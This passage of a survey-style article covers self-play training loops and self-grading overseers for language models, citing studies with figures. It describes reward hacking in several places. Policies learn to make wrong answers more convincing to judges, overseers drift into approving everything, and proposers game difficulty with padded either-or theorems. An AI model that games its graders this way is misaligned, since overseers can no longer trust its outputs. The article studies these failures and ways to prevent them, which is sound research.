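This check still lets some mistakes through. Suppose a factory has 500 hours of labour available but its best plan needs only 300. A solver that omits the labour limit gets the same profit and receives credit for a wrong formulation. The software also can't check whether the written description includes every constraint in the proposer's formulation.

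Jiang and colleagues also give partial credit. Code that fails to run earns 0.1 of the available code score, and a flawed formulation earns between 0.05 and 0.20 of the formulation score, depending on how many checks it passes before failing one. This gives GRPO a training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. But the model may learn to collect only the partial credit, so these amounts need to stay well below the reward for a correct answer.

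### What verification costs

Running the checks takes some computation. In Pu and colleagues' setup, the proposer writes 128 candidate tasks per step, so testing each program twice takes 256 runs. Each program runs in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, with a limit of 10 seconds. Most short programs finish far sooner, but if every run reached the limit, running one step's checks one after another would take about 43 minutes. OPT-Zero allows 60 seconds because optimization problems can take longer.

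Estimating difficulty may take more computation than checking validity. If the solver attempts each candidate eight times, scoring all 128 candidates requires 1,024 answers, compared with 128 for the solver's own training. A gate that rejects invalid tasks before the solver attempts them can save some of this work.

Building a reliable checker is often the harder part. Even in mathematics, Plesner and colleagues note that a simple text comparison would reject 1/e² − 1/6 when the answer key says (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. The checker needs software that can recognize algebraically equivalent expressions, and a programming task needs tests that cover unusual inputs.

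He and colleagues list other fields where checking is much easier than solving, such as formal proofs, arithmetic puzzles and finding integrals. But many useful tasks have no such check. A program can count the bullet points in a summary, but it can't reliably tell whether the summary leaves out something important, so a loop that trains on summaries still needs a person or a model to judge them.

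## Why do verified tasks still become useless, and what prevents it?

A checker can certify that a task has a right answer, but not that solving it will teach the model anything. Pu and colleagues met this limit even in their stable runs with the strict gate, where learning stalled. Fewer than 1% of late proposals entered the pool, so at most about one new task arrived for every eight the solver practised.

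Pu and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the proposer's limited ability to invent new problems. Changing the gate can't raise the ceiling, because a gate only selects from what the proposer writes. Originality alone isn't enough, because a new and valid task may be unrelated to the problems the designer wants the model to solve.

### What makes a task worth learning from

Liu and colleagues, who see self-play as a self-generated curriculum rather than a game, explain the problem in terms of learnable information. They start from the idea that the best explanation of some data is the one with the shortest total description, counting both the model and whatever the model fails to predict. For a learner with limited parameters and limited computing time, they look for the model P that minimizes

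|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where X is the data that the loop generates. The first term is the length of the model's own description. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the model has made its predictions. At the minimum, the first term is called epiplexity, and Liu and colleagues use it to measure learnable information. The second term is what still looks random to this learner.

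Suppose a loop produces 1,000 answers, each a whole number from 0 to 7, so listing them takes 3,000 bits. The table gives illustrative figures for three such sets.

| Answers | Bits to describe the best model | Bits left unpredicted |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Random | 10 | 3,000 |
| Follow a complicated rule | 400 | 0 |

Only the answers that follow the rule offer much to learn. Trivial tasks, such as the "return number * 3" program in PopuLoRA's baseline, resemble the answers that are always 0, and programs with unpredictable output resemble the random ones. A task's value also depends on the learner, because the answers look random if the rule is too complicated for the learner to store or apply.

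When a model generates its own training data, it only transforms what is already in its weights. This adds little or no new information in Shannon's sense, which ignores how much computation a task takes. The model can still learn from the data because a task can be much harder in one direction than in the other. Multiplying two primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so a proposer can set problems that it couldn't solve itself. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's abduction tasks, in which the solver works back from a program's output to an input, use the same kind of gap. If the gap is too wide, as with primes hundreds of digits long, the solver learns nothing from the task.

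Liu and colleagues conclude that a loop lasts only if the proposer and judge improve along with the solver, the model's size or reasoning time grows, and the loop brings in outside information. Their position paper offers these as design principles rather than a tested recipe. Finding the best possible model within a budget is impractical, so designers need a proxy. They usually use the solver's pass rate, but a 50% pass rate could come from either a useful problem or a coin flip.

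Rewarding the right difficulty can go wrong even when every task is solvable. A student project at Stanford trained a solver with half a billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A tiny separate network chose the difficulty settings, and a program generated solvable puzzles from them. The network's reward was p(1 − p), where p is the solver's pass rate, so it was highest when half the attempts succeeded.

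The learned curriculum did worst of the four the project compared, with 40.5% accuracy against 44.1% for a hand-designed schedule, 49.4% for random settings and 59.0% for a fixed dataset. The network had settled on one hard difficulty level. A stronger bonus for variety raised accuracy to about 51%, and adding a rule that half of each batch come from the fixed dataset raised it to 58.3%. This is weak evidence, since the test had only 50 puzzles and the proposer wasn't a language model, but larger experiments have found similar problems.

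### New problems or new wording?

R-Zero already penalizes its proposer for repetition, but the penalty compares only the wording of questions in the current batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways around it. The proposer can repeat questions from earlier rounds, or it can keep the same solution method and change the story. For example, a question about 10 chickens and rabbits with 28 legs reduces to the same pair of equations as one about 10 motorcycles and cars with 28 wheels, with four rabbits or four cars as the solution.

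During R-Zero training, the penalty fell while repetition rose. GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar earlier ones, and the share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84%.

R-Diverse compares methods instead of wording. A coding model translates each question into a Python function with generic variable names, which strips out the story, and a second model turns the function into a vector. The trainer then compares this vector with those of questions from earlier rounds. If m is a question's similarity to its closest predecessor and a is its average similarity to all of them, the penalty for repeating history is

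0.5 · max(0, m − 0.5) + 0.5 · max(0, a − 0.25)

A question with m = 0.9 and a = 0.35 loses 0.25. The difficulty reward is at most 0.5 in this system, so the penalty removes at least half of it. The average matters because a question can differ from each earlier one and still fall in a crowded area. R-Diverse also fills 30% of the solver's training data with earlier questions so that the solver doesn't forget old skills.

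With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse raised the average mathematics score from 42.6 to 52.6 over five rounds. R-Zero again peaked in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. Removing the memory of past questions lowered R-Diverse's final score to 49.6, and removing the comparison of methods lowered it to 50.5, so both parts seem to help.

R-Diverse still takes its labels from the solver's votes, as R-Zero does. A reward for novelty could make these labels less accurate by favouring strange or ambiguous questions.

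Li and colleagues partly checked for this by having GPT-4o answer 200 questions from each round. The first-round solver matched GPT-4o on 55.0% of the first round's questions and 41.0% of the fifth's. They interpret this as evidence that the questions got harder, but ambiguous questions would also lower agreement. Each round's solver matched GPT-4o on about 50% of the next round's questions, so the proposer was still targeting the intended difficulty.

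*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) also rewards novelty, but measures it using the solver's own internal representations. It trains a detector on the solver's representations of problems it has already practised, and the proposer loses reward when the detector classifies a new problem as familiar. This needs only a record of past problems, and Lee and colleagues report that it let models keep improving on mathematics and coding tests over many more rounds. One possible weakness is that if the solver wrongly represents two different problems as alike, the detector would also treat them as alike.

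### Problems that lead towards a goal

A proposer could avoid repetition forever by writing original problems that nobody cares about. One way to prevent this is to give it a list of problems that the solver can't yet solve and ask for stepping stones towards them. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, by Luke Bailey and colleagues at Stanford University, tested this on 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts three roles from the same 7-billion-parameter model:

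1. The proposer sees an unsolved theorem and writes a simpler, related one.
2. The solver tries to prove each original theorem and each new one eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. A judge called the guide scores each new theorem for its relevance to the unsolved one and the clarity of its statement.

The guide gives up to 5 points for relevance, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. A theorem with a very complicated conclusion scores zero overall. The proposer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by one minus the solver's success rate. Theorems the solver never proves earn nothing, and neither do the easiest 30% in the batch. If a theorem gets 4 points for relevance, 1 for simplicity and 1 for its assumptions, and the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer gets 6 × 0.75, or 4.5. The maximum with eight attempts is 8 × 7/8,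 or 7, because the solver must prove the theorem at least once.

Without the guide, the proposer eventually produced mostly long either-or statements. More than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long. Lean accepted proofs of these theorems because they were true. Without the guide, the solver also had more solvable theorems to train on, but it solved fewer of the original ones. An either-or statement is true if any one part is true, so a proposer can probably adjust its difficulty by adding parts without adding useful mathematics.

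Bailey and colleagues ran the full method for 200 rounds and fitted a curve to the share of original theorems solved at least once. They estimate that this share would eventually level off at 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is small given that the estimate varied by about 1.1% when they fitted the curve to random halves of the data. But the version with the guide was ahead throughout training, so chance is a less likely explanation.

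Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem mattered more than the guide. When Bailey and colleagues removed both, self-play did no better than reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone. The full method's estimated limit was 7% higher than that baseline's, and most of this gain remained when they removed only the guide. A frozen proposer that saw the unsolved theorems also beat the baseline, but the solver soon mastered the tasks that proposer could write.

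The full method solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the baseline never solved. It also solved more theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters, but the comparison favours the smaller model, which had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem over 200 rounds and needed to succeed only once. The larger model had four attempts at each theorem.

The guide can't help if the solver becomes too predictable. When Bailey and colleagues tried CISPO, which compares answers within a group as GRPO does, the solver's entropy collapsed. It proved a given theorem in either every attempt or none. The proposer then got no reward for nearly all new theorems, and the final result was essentially the same as using CISPO without self-play. The main version avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.

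A guide that shares weights with the model it judges could also change its standards during training. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by freezing the guide and giving the solver and proposer separate weights, so their results don't show that one set of weights could safely play all three roles. Even a frozen guide may share the proposer's blind spots.

Human help probably reduced this problem. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the generated theorems, looked for flaws and told the guide to penalize them. The guide's final instructions tell it to penalize conclusions made of unrelated alternatives, the failure that appeared without the guide. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model can apply a good rubric than that it can work out for itself what makes a theorem useful.

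Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the most useful stepping stones will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to favour theorems that soon lead to a proof of the original one. Lean would then indirectly check the guide's judgments, although a theorem could still get credit for progress it didn't cause.

### Bugs that resemble real ones

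In some fields, a task can be relevant and well formed but still unlike anything a user would bring to the model. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with one 7-billion-parameter model that acts as both proposer, inserting bugs into correct programs, and solver, repairing them. A bug is valid if the program still runs but fails at least one test. The proposer's reward is 1 for a valid bug that the solver fixes in one, two or three of four attempts, −0.2 for a valid bug that it fixes in all or none of them, and −1 for an invalid bug.

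The tests check whether a change breaks a program, but not whether a programmer would make that mistake. In ordinary self-play, the model at first got better at repairing realistic bugs and then got worse, especially on bugs that people wrote or edited, even as it kept getting better at repairing the bugs it generated itself.

Anchored Self-Play adds a set of 900 reference bugs. The solver practices partly on these bugs instead of only on generated ones, and the proposer gets a small bonus when its changes to a program resemble those in the reference set. An outside model turns each change into a vector, which is scored by its average similarity to the five closest reference changes. The trainer subtracts the recent average from this score, so the proposer gains only by writing bugs that are more realistic than its usual ones.

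Choi and colleagues tested the model on 127 programming tasks, each with four buggy versions from different sources. The table shows the share it repaired.

| Training | Human-written bugs | Human-edited model bugs | Qwen-7B bugs | GPT-OSS-20B bugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 25.8% |
| Solver only, with reference bugs | 58.3% | 30.7% | 10.2% | 12.6% | 27.9% |
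| Ordinary self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| Anchored Self-Play | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

Anchoring raised the average by 7.0 points over ordinary self-play, but most of the gain came on bugs in model-written code. The gain was only 3.4 points across the two groups of bugs that people wrote or edited, and 1.3 points on purely human-written bugs. That last gain amounts to about two of the 127 tasks, too few to distinguish from chance.

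The reference bugs were not enough by themselves, as a solver that practised on them alongside bugs from a frozen proposer averaged only 27.9%. Within self-play, adding reference bugs to the solver's practice raised the average by 0.4 points and the similarity bonus alone raised it by 1.8, while using both raised it by 7.0. Choi and colleagues suggest that the bonus makes the generated bugs more realistic, while the reference bugs keep the solver in practice as the generated bugs change.

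The choice of reference bugs also matters. Using only human-written bugs as references gave the best repair rate on human-written bugs, 67.5%, but a rate of only 11.8% on the Qwen bugs. Choi and colleagues saw some benefit with as few as 50 references, and more references helped further.

The main test favours anchoring because the test's bugs come from the same four sources as the reference set. On DebugBench, a separate set of 1,340 buggy Python programs, the anchored model repaired 60.3%, compared with 58.7% for ordinary self-play. When Choi and colleagues trained a model on part of DebugBench and tested it on the rest, it repaired 66.3%, compared with 58.7% for ordinary self-play. Anchoring therefore seems to help most with the kinds of bug the designer already has examples of.

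Choi and colleagues also tried separate weights for the two roles. In ordinary self-play, the average was 19.6% with separate weights and 20.9% with shared weights. With anchoring, it was 34.8% with separate weights and 35.5% with shared weights. They conclude that the drift comes from rewarding only test results rather than from sharing weights. However, the 20.9% for ordinary self-play is far below the 29.1% in their main results. Anchoring could add about 7 points or nearly 15, depending on which figure is right.

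### Text from outside the model

A reference set can steer the proposer, but a few hundred examples contain limited new information. *SPICE* (2025) instead has the proposer write tasks from a large collection of web documents. This gives the proposer facts that the solver may not know, whereas in a closed loop both roles draw on the same weights. For example, a task based on a document can teach the model the population of an unfamiliar town, which it couldn't learn by questioning itself. Search Self-play, described earlier, gets a similar advantage by letting its proposer use a search engine.

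*SPICE* reports larger gains than other self-play methods on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. This supports Liu and colleagues' argument that a loop should seek outside information, although they add that the information must lead to tasks that suit the solver's current ability. If a document is wrong, a task based on it may also train the solver to repeat the error.

Outside examples can make the proposed tasks more varied, even without a large collection of documents. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of human-written instructions usually led proposers to cover a wider range of tasks.

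### How long have the benefits lasted?

R-Zero also looked healthy for its first three rounds, so the length of each experiment matters as much as the size of its gain.

| Method | Outside material | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse | A coding model and a model that turns code into vectors | 5 rounds, with 75 solver steps in total |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | 3,323 theorems, Lean, a hand-written rubric and 2,048 example ratings from GPT-4.1 mini | 200 rounds, with about 8 million generated responses |
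| Anchored Self-Play | 900 tasks with tests and correct solutions, 900 reference bugs and a model that turns code into vectors | 120 steps |

R-Diverse has the shortest record. R-Zero had completed 45 solver steps when it peaked, so R-Diverse has shown an advantage for only 30 steps beyond that point. It was still improving when the experiment ended, but a few more rounds could change the result. Yu and colleagues studied a related method that trains a model on its own labels, and found that two mathematics models gained 3.2 and 5.3 points over three rounds, but further rounds brought little improvement or made them worse.

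The code-repair experiment in Anchored Self-Play ran for about 48 hours on eight H100 GPUs. If each step covered 64 tasks, with four bugs per task and four repair attempts per bug, the run produced at most about 154,000 responses. In the Lean experiment without a guide, the proposer's shift toward long either-or theorems became clear only after about 4 million responses. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but a failure that develops this slowly could easily have gone unnoticed in the code-repair experiment.

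## Can a model grade itself with the same weights?

When no program can check a model's answers, using the model being trained as the grader usually takes the fewest extra resources. Soft-SVeRL, a self-grading loop built by Dash and colleagues, is the most direct test of this approach so far. They chose instructions with requirements that fixed rules can check, such as length limits and banned words. They kept these rules out of the reward and used them to measure accuracy, so they could tell whether a rising reward came from better answers.

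The model in training is Command R7B, which has 7 billion parameters. A separate model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the checklists that the overseer uses to grade each answer. The checklists usually have five to eight yes-or-no items.

### What a checklist adds

Even a larger model is unreliable when it gives a single verdict on a whole answer. GPT-OSS-20B, a separate model with 20 billion parameters, approved 48% of the answers that followed every rule and 34% of those that didn't. Youden's index, the difference between these rates, was only 0.14. When GPT-OSS-20B judged one requirement at a time, it approved 87% of the requirements that were met and 28% of those that weren't, for an index of 0.59.

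Some of the apparent errors were not mistakes. A model asked whether an answer lists two science fiction books may reject *1984* as political fiction, while the rule checks only that the list has two items.

A checklist also averages out some of the noise. If the overseer's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the average over K items is at most 1/(4K), compared with at most 1/4 for a single verdict. The drawback is that an answer can get partial credit, so one that breaks one of six requirements can still earn up to 0.83.

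Checklists help most when the overseer is weak. After 500 steps of training with GPT-OSS-20B as the overseer, Command R7B scored 84.2% on IFEval when the overseer used checklists and 80.8% when it gave whole-answer verdicts. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, whole-answer verdicts did slightly better, at 85.6% compared with 85.0% for checklists.

### How the overseer became permissive

In Dash and colleagues' unprotected run, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They attribute this failure to always-yes collapse, which they say occurred because the two roles share blind spots and leniency raises the reward.

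As the toy overseer showed, training can reinforce leniency directly or spread it through the shared weights as a side effect. Dash and colleagues say the run trained both roles jointly on the overseer's reward, which would allow both effects, but they don't measure them separately.

They also infer the collapse from reward rising while accuracy fell. A more direct test would be to give the overseer the same set of wrong answers throughout training and count how many it approves. The runs had no KL penalty, so it's unclear how much one would have slowed the decline.

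### Four ways to stabilize self-grading

Soft-SVeRL's first safeguard is to collect several votes on each checklist item. An item passes if at least 75% of the votes are yes. The table shows how an item's chance of passing depends on the chance that each vote is yes.

| Item | Chance of yes per vote | Passes with 1 vote | Passes with 3 votes | Passes with 8 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement met | 90% | 90% | 73% | 96% |
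| Requirement not met, occasional error | 30% | 30% | 3% | 1% |
| Requirement not met, consistent error | 80% | 80% | 51% | 80% |

Voting removes the overseer's occasional errors, but not errors it makes most of the time. It also adds work, since eight answers per instruction, six checklist items and eight votes on each item require 384 verdicts, though each is only one word long.

The second safeguard is to train the overseer on a fixed set of examples with known labels, rewarding it when its verdict matches the label. These examples define what counts as meeting a requirement, regardless of what the policy tends to produce. They work better at preventing collapse than at reversing it, because under GRPO they produce no gradient once the overseer always outputs "yes". Even if it still outputs "no" 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight sampled verdicts contain a "no", and the other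 groups produce no gradient.

The labelled examples may not resemble the current policy's answers, so Soft-SVeRL also replays recent answers as training data for the overseer, labelled by the overseer's own votes. An item counts as met if at least 75% of the votes are yes and as unmet if at most 37.5% are, and the trainer discards anything in between. Training on these labels can entrench an error the overseer makes consistently. With eight votes, the unmet requirement in the last row of the table would enter the replay data as met 80% of the time and as unmet 1% of the time.

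The last safeguard penalizes yes votes on answers that failed at least one item. Dash and colleagues exempt fully successful answers so that the penalty doesn't suppress deserved approvals, but it still applies to many correct votes. Suppose an answer has three bullet points and mentions Paris, as required, but uses the banned word "travel". If the overseer gives eight yes votes for the bullet points, eight for Paris and two for avoiding "travel", the penalty applies to all 18 votes, 16 of which are right.

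This may be why the penalty's weight needs tuning. The table shows IFEval scores after 100 steps, with labelled examples in every trained version.

| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
| 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
| 3 votes, with replay | 76.27% |
| 8 votes, with replay | 77.02% |

The order of the results is plausible, but the differences between them are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval around a single score could extend as far as 3.5 points in either direction. Dash and colleagues also tried several learning rates and reported the best run for each version, which tends to inflate small gains. No version left out the labelled examples or the penalty entirely, so the experiment can't show which safeguard prevented the collapse.

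Soft-SVeRL also can't rule out a later collapse. The stabilized runs lasted a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, and R-Zero improved for several rounds before it declined. Soft-SVeRL shows that a model can learn from its own verdicts for 100 steps if it also has labelled examples, but not that self-grading is stable.

### Would a separate overseer do better?

Dash and colleagues also trained the same policy with separate overseers that didn't change during training. All of these runs except the one with fixed rules used checklists from DeepSeek-R1.

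| Overseer | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, with all four safeguards | 77.0% | – | – |
| Frozen copy of the initial model | – | 73.8% | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Fixed rules | – | 87.2% | 88.9% |

The frozen copy avoided a collapse, but the policy learned nothing from it. The stabilized model did better, probably because it had labelled examples and more votes per item. Dash and colleagues didn't train a separate 7-billion-parameter overseer on the same labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether sharing weights helped or hurt.

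The larger overseers did much better, but they were both larger than the self-grading model and separate from it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that an overseer's quality alone can make a large difference. It trained policies against two separate overseers and compared the results with the majority verdict of a panel of stronger models. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time, peaked at step 200. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed 92% of the time, was still improving at the last checkpoint, but some of the reward it gained came from answers that the panel rejected.

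An overseer's mistakes matter most when it wrongly approves outputs that the policy can learn to produce. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found this by training one model against several flawed versions of an exact reward. Training with a language model judge for 150 steps raised the held-out score from 73.1% to 86.5%, compared with 87.1% for the exact reward. A short run can therefore go well with an imperfect overseer if the policy doesn't find the overseer's weaknesses.

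The checklist is another source of outside help. Training with GPT-OSS-20B reached 75.1% at step 200 when Command R7B's initial version wrote the checklists, compared with 82.4% when DeepSeek-R1 wrote them. A model that wrote its own checklists, graded itself and had no labels would probably do considerably worse than Soft-SVeRL.

### Shared and frozen overseers of the same size

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, compared shared and frozen overseers of the same size. They used Scale-RAE, a model that can generate images and assess them. The shared overseer used the model's current weights, while the frozen one used its original weights. The policy trained the same way in both versions, and the reward was how strongly the overseer favoured "yes" when asked whether an image matched its prompt. They ran each version five times.

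| Measure | Frozen overseer | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Change in DPG-Bench, a similar test with detailed prompts | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Overseer's ability to tell good images from bad ones after training | 0.812 | 0.630 |

The last row shows how often the overseer scores a good image above a bad one for the same prompt, so 0.5 equals random guessing. Chen and Pan built this test before training and kept it fixed. The shared overseer got worse at it even though a stop-gradient prevented the reward from training the verdicts directly. This is good evidence that learning to generate can damage a shared overseer as a side effect.

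At least in this image model, freezing the overseer prevented only about a fifth of the drop in GenEval score. The policy still learned to produce coherent images that the original overseer scored highly but that didn't match the prompt, such as a van instead of a truck.

A frozen overseer also becomes less reliable as the policy changes. The rank correlation between its scores and those of three outside models fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. Chen and Pan tried updating the overseer on new images that it had labelled itself, but each of five updates helped less than the one before. A KL penalty could not replace these updates, because quality still fell when the penalty was weak enough to allow learning. Quality recovered when outside models scored a small share of the images.

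Freezing the scorer doesn't consistently delay failure. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which a model was rewarded for its own certainty. The policy began exploiting a frozen scorer near step 100, while a scorer that changed with the policy held up for 150 steps, although similar rewards collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. The review concludes that safeguards without an outside signal can delay collapse but can't correct an error on which the model consistently agrees with itself.

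### When wrong answers become more convincing

Language models can also learn to exploit an overseer that doesn't change. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train with DPO to prefer the ones it approved. The model answered with its reasoning mode off, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the share of its answers that were approved had risen from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%.

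Zhou had a frozen copy of the original model grade answers from before and after a round of training, to find out whether the answers or the overseer had changed. It approved 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. The later mistakes were more convincing, and not just to Qwen. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's approval of wrong answers rose from 76% to 92%, and a panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to approve still accepted 55%. Rewarding correct answers instead of approved ones raised accuracy by 3 points without this rise in approval of wrong answers, so the problem came from the reward rather than from DPO.

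The possible inflation depends on how often the policy is wrong. The gap between approval and accuracy is

gap = (share of wrong answers) × (wrong answers approved) − (share of right answers) × (right answers rejected)

where the approved and rejected terms are rates. The gap therefore can't exceed the share of wrong answers. For a model with 20% accuracy, it can reach 80 points. On a related test with reasoning on, where accuracy was 84%, the limit was 16 points and the measured gap was about 9.

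Zhou found that requiring the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's worked much better than adding judges. The judge then approved 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the solution before grading. For the training reward, Zhou used a stricter version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer and approved only an exact match. In three runs, it approved none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy still didn't improve.

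This works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, under its restrictions, solved about 20%. In an ordinary shared-weight loop, both roles would have more similar abilities and might make the same mistake independently. On programming problems, committing to a solution first helped the larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it can't grade a summary or an email.

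The inflation isn't inevitable either. It appeared in three of five runs when Zhou repeated the original experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge.

### Do labels stop the overseer from approving everything?

An overseer can learn to approve everything even if it is rewarded for correct verdicts. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a calculation in *PROVE*. Suppose an overseer can't see the evidence it needs, and a correct verdict earns 10 points. If the policy's answer is right with probability p, approving it earns 10p on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). At p = 0.87, that is 8.7 points for approving and 1.3 for rejecting. The overseer gains less by checking as the policy becomes more reliable.

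A larger penalty for approving wrong answers can reverse this, but the penalty has to grow with the policy's accuracy. If a correct verdict earns 1, a mistake costs 1, and approving a wrong answer costs an extra λ, rejecting without evidence pays more only when

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

| Share of answers that are right | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

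Luo and colleagues instead make the reward depend on whether the overseer received the evidence. Without the evidence, the overseer loses 1 point for approving and none for rejecting, whatever the answer. With the evidence, it gains 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Something outside the model has to check that the evidence arrived. For example, a checklist overseer could quote the words that mention Paris, and a program could confirm that they appear in the answer. This check wouldn't work for a requirement to leave something out.

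Balancing the labels also reduces the incentive to always output "yes". An overseer that does so scores 87% when 87% of the labels are "yes", but only 50% when the labels are evenly divided.

The design of the training pairs matters in a similar way in *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. Software tests determined the reward for both roles. When comparing, the model gave each program a score v between 0 and 1, and its reward for that program was 1 − |v − y|, where y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one.

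Even with true labels, Singh and colleagues saw two kinds of collapse. The overseer learned to give every program a score of 0.5, which guarantees half the reward but doesn't distinguish better programs from worse ones. They fixed this by rewarding the overseer only when its score was within 0.2 of the true label. The policy also drifted towards writing empty programs, which the overseer could easily recognize as wrong. To prevent this, they trained the overseer only on pairs with at least one correct program.

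This rule raises the average reward for always approving. An overseer that gives every program the top score earns 1 on a pair of correct programs and 0.5 on a mixed pair, for an average of 0.75 if the two kinds of pair are equally common. An overseer that distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones earns more, so the labels still discourage blanket approval, but less strongly than they would with only mixed pairs.

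After 150 steps, the trained model solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems on three programming benchmarks than a model trained only to write programs, with the same number of responses per problem. Singh and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its accuracy on separate problems, so a late decline wouldn't show in the results. More importantly, the policy's reward came from tests, not the overseer, so a permissive overseer couldn't inflate it as one did in Soft-SVeRL.

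*RL Tango* (2025) partly removes that protection by letting the overseer influence the policy's reward. It alternates between training the two roles, which are separate models, and rewards the overseer when its final verdict is correct. The policy's reward combines a fixed check of the final answer with the overseer's judgments of individual steps. The overseer's reward depends only on its final verdict, so it could still be wrong about the steps.

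*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) comes closer to full self-grading. One model acts as both a policy that answers questions and a critic that compares those answers with an expert's. The expert's answer is known in advance, so the critic's judgments can be scored without a separate check, and approving every answer doesn't help it tell the two apart. Half of the critic's training examples use earlier policy answers, to keep it from forgetting weaknesses the policy exploited before. The paper reports that one model with shared weights performed better than two separate models. But the method needs an expert answer to every training question, and the critic may learn to recognize the expert's style instead of correct reasoning.

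## How far do sparse human checks go?

*Escaping the Verifier* requires an expert answer to every training question. People can rarely supply that many, but they can often check a small share of a training loop's outputs. They can use these checks to test whether the overseer has drifted, to correct it, or to deter bad answers by penalizing the ones they catch. These uses require very different numbers of labels.

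Many experiments use gold labels, which are correct answers or verdicts collected in advance, in place of a human checker. A program can compare a stored answer such as "42" with any number of new responses with almost no extra work. But a person's verdict on an essay applies only to that essay, so every new essay needs a new check, and the person may also be wrong. Experiments with gold labels can therefore underestimate how much work human checks take and how often people make mistakes.

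### Measuring drift

If a share e of outputs contain an error, n random checks will find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − e), or roughly 3/e.

The labour involved depends on the task. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four undergraduates label 864 mathematical proofs. Two people judged each proof and a third settled disagreements. The work took about 90 hours, or 6.25 minutes per proof. The table uses this figure.

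| Error rate | Checks for a 95% chance of finding an error | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 6 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 31 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 312 hours |

Finding one error doesn't show that errors are becoming more common. Suppose an overseer used to approve 30% of bad answers and now approves 40%. An audit would need about 350 bad answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

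Large drifts are much easier to detect. When Zhou extended the self-grading experiment to five rounds, an audit of 128 questions was enough to show that approval had risen to about 90% while accuracy stayed near 20%. An audit of that size measures accuracy to within about 7 points either way, which is small compared with the 70-point gap. The audit used stored answers that neither the policy nor the judge saw. Keeping them separate matters because an overseer that has trained on the audit questions may do well on those and badly on others.

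### Deterring bad answers

An audit doesn't give the policy any reason to improve unless it affects the reward. Suppose a bad answer gains g if nobody checks it and loses P if someone does, while a good answer earns zero. If people check a random fraction q of answers, a bad answer earns (1 − q)g − qP on average. This is negative only if

P > g · (1 − q)/q

| Share of answers checked | Penalty needed | Standard deviation of a bad answer's reward at that penalty |
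|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × gain | 1 × gain |
| 10% | 9 × gain | 3 × gain |
| 1% | 99 × gain | 10 × gain |

Rare, large penalties make learning noisy, as the last column shows. At q = 1%, 99 bad answers out of 100 earn the full gain, and the remaining one loses 99 times as much. Doubling the penalty to 198 times the gain makes the average clearly negative, but it also doubles the standard deviation. Estimating that average with a standard error of half its size would then take about 1,600 bad answers, of which people would catch about 16. Each penalty also applies to the whole answer, so it discourages the good parts along with the bad.

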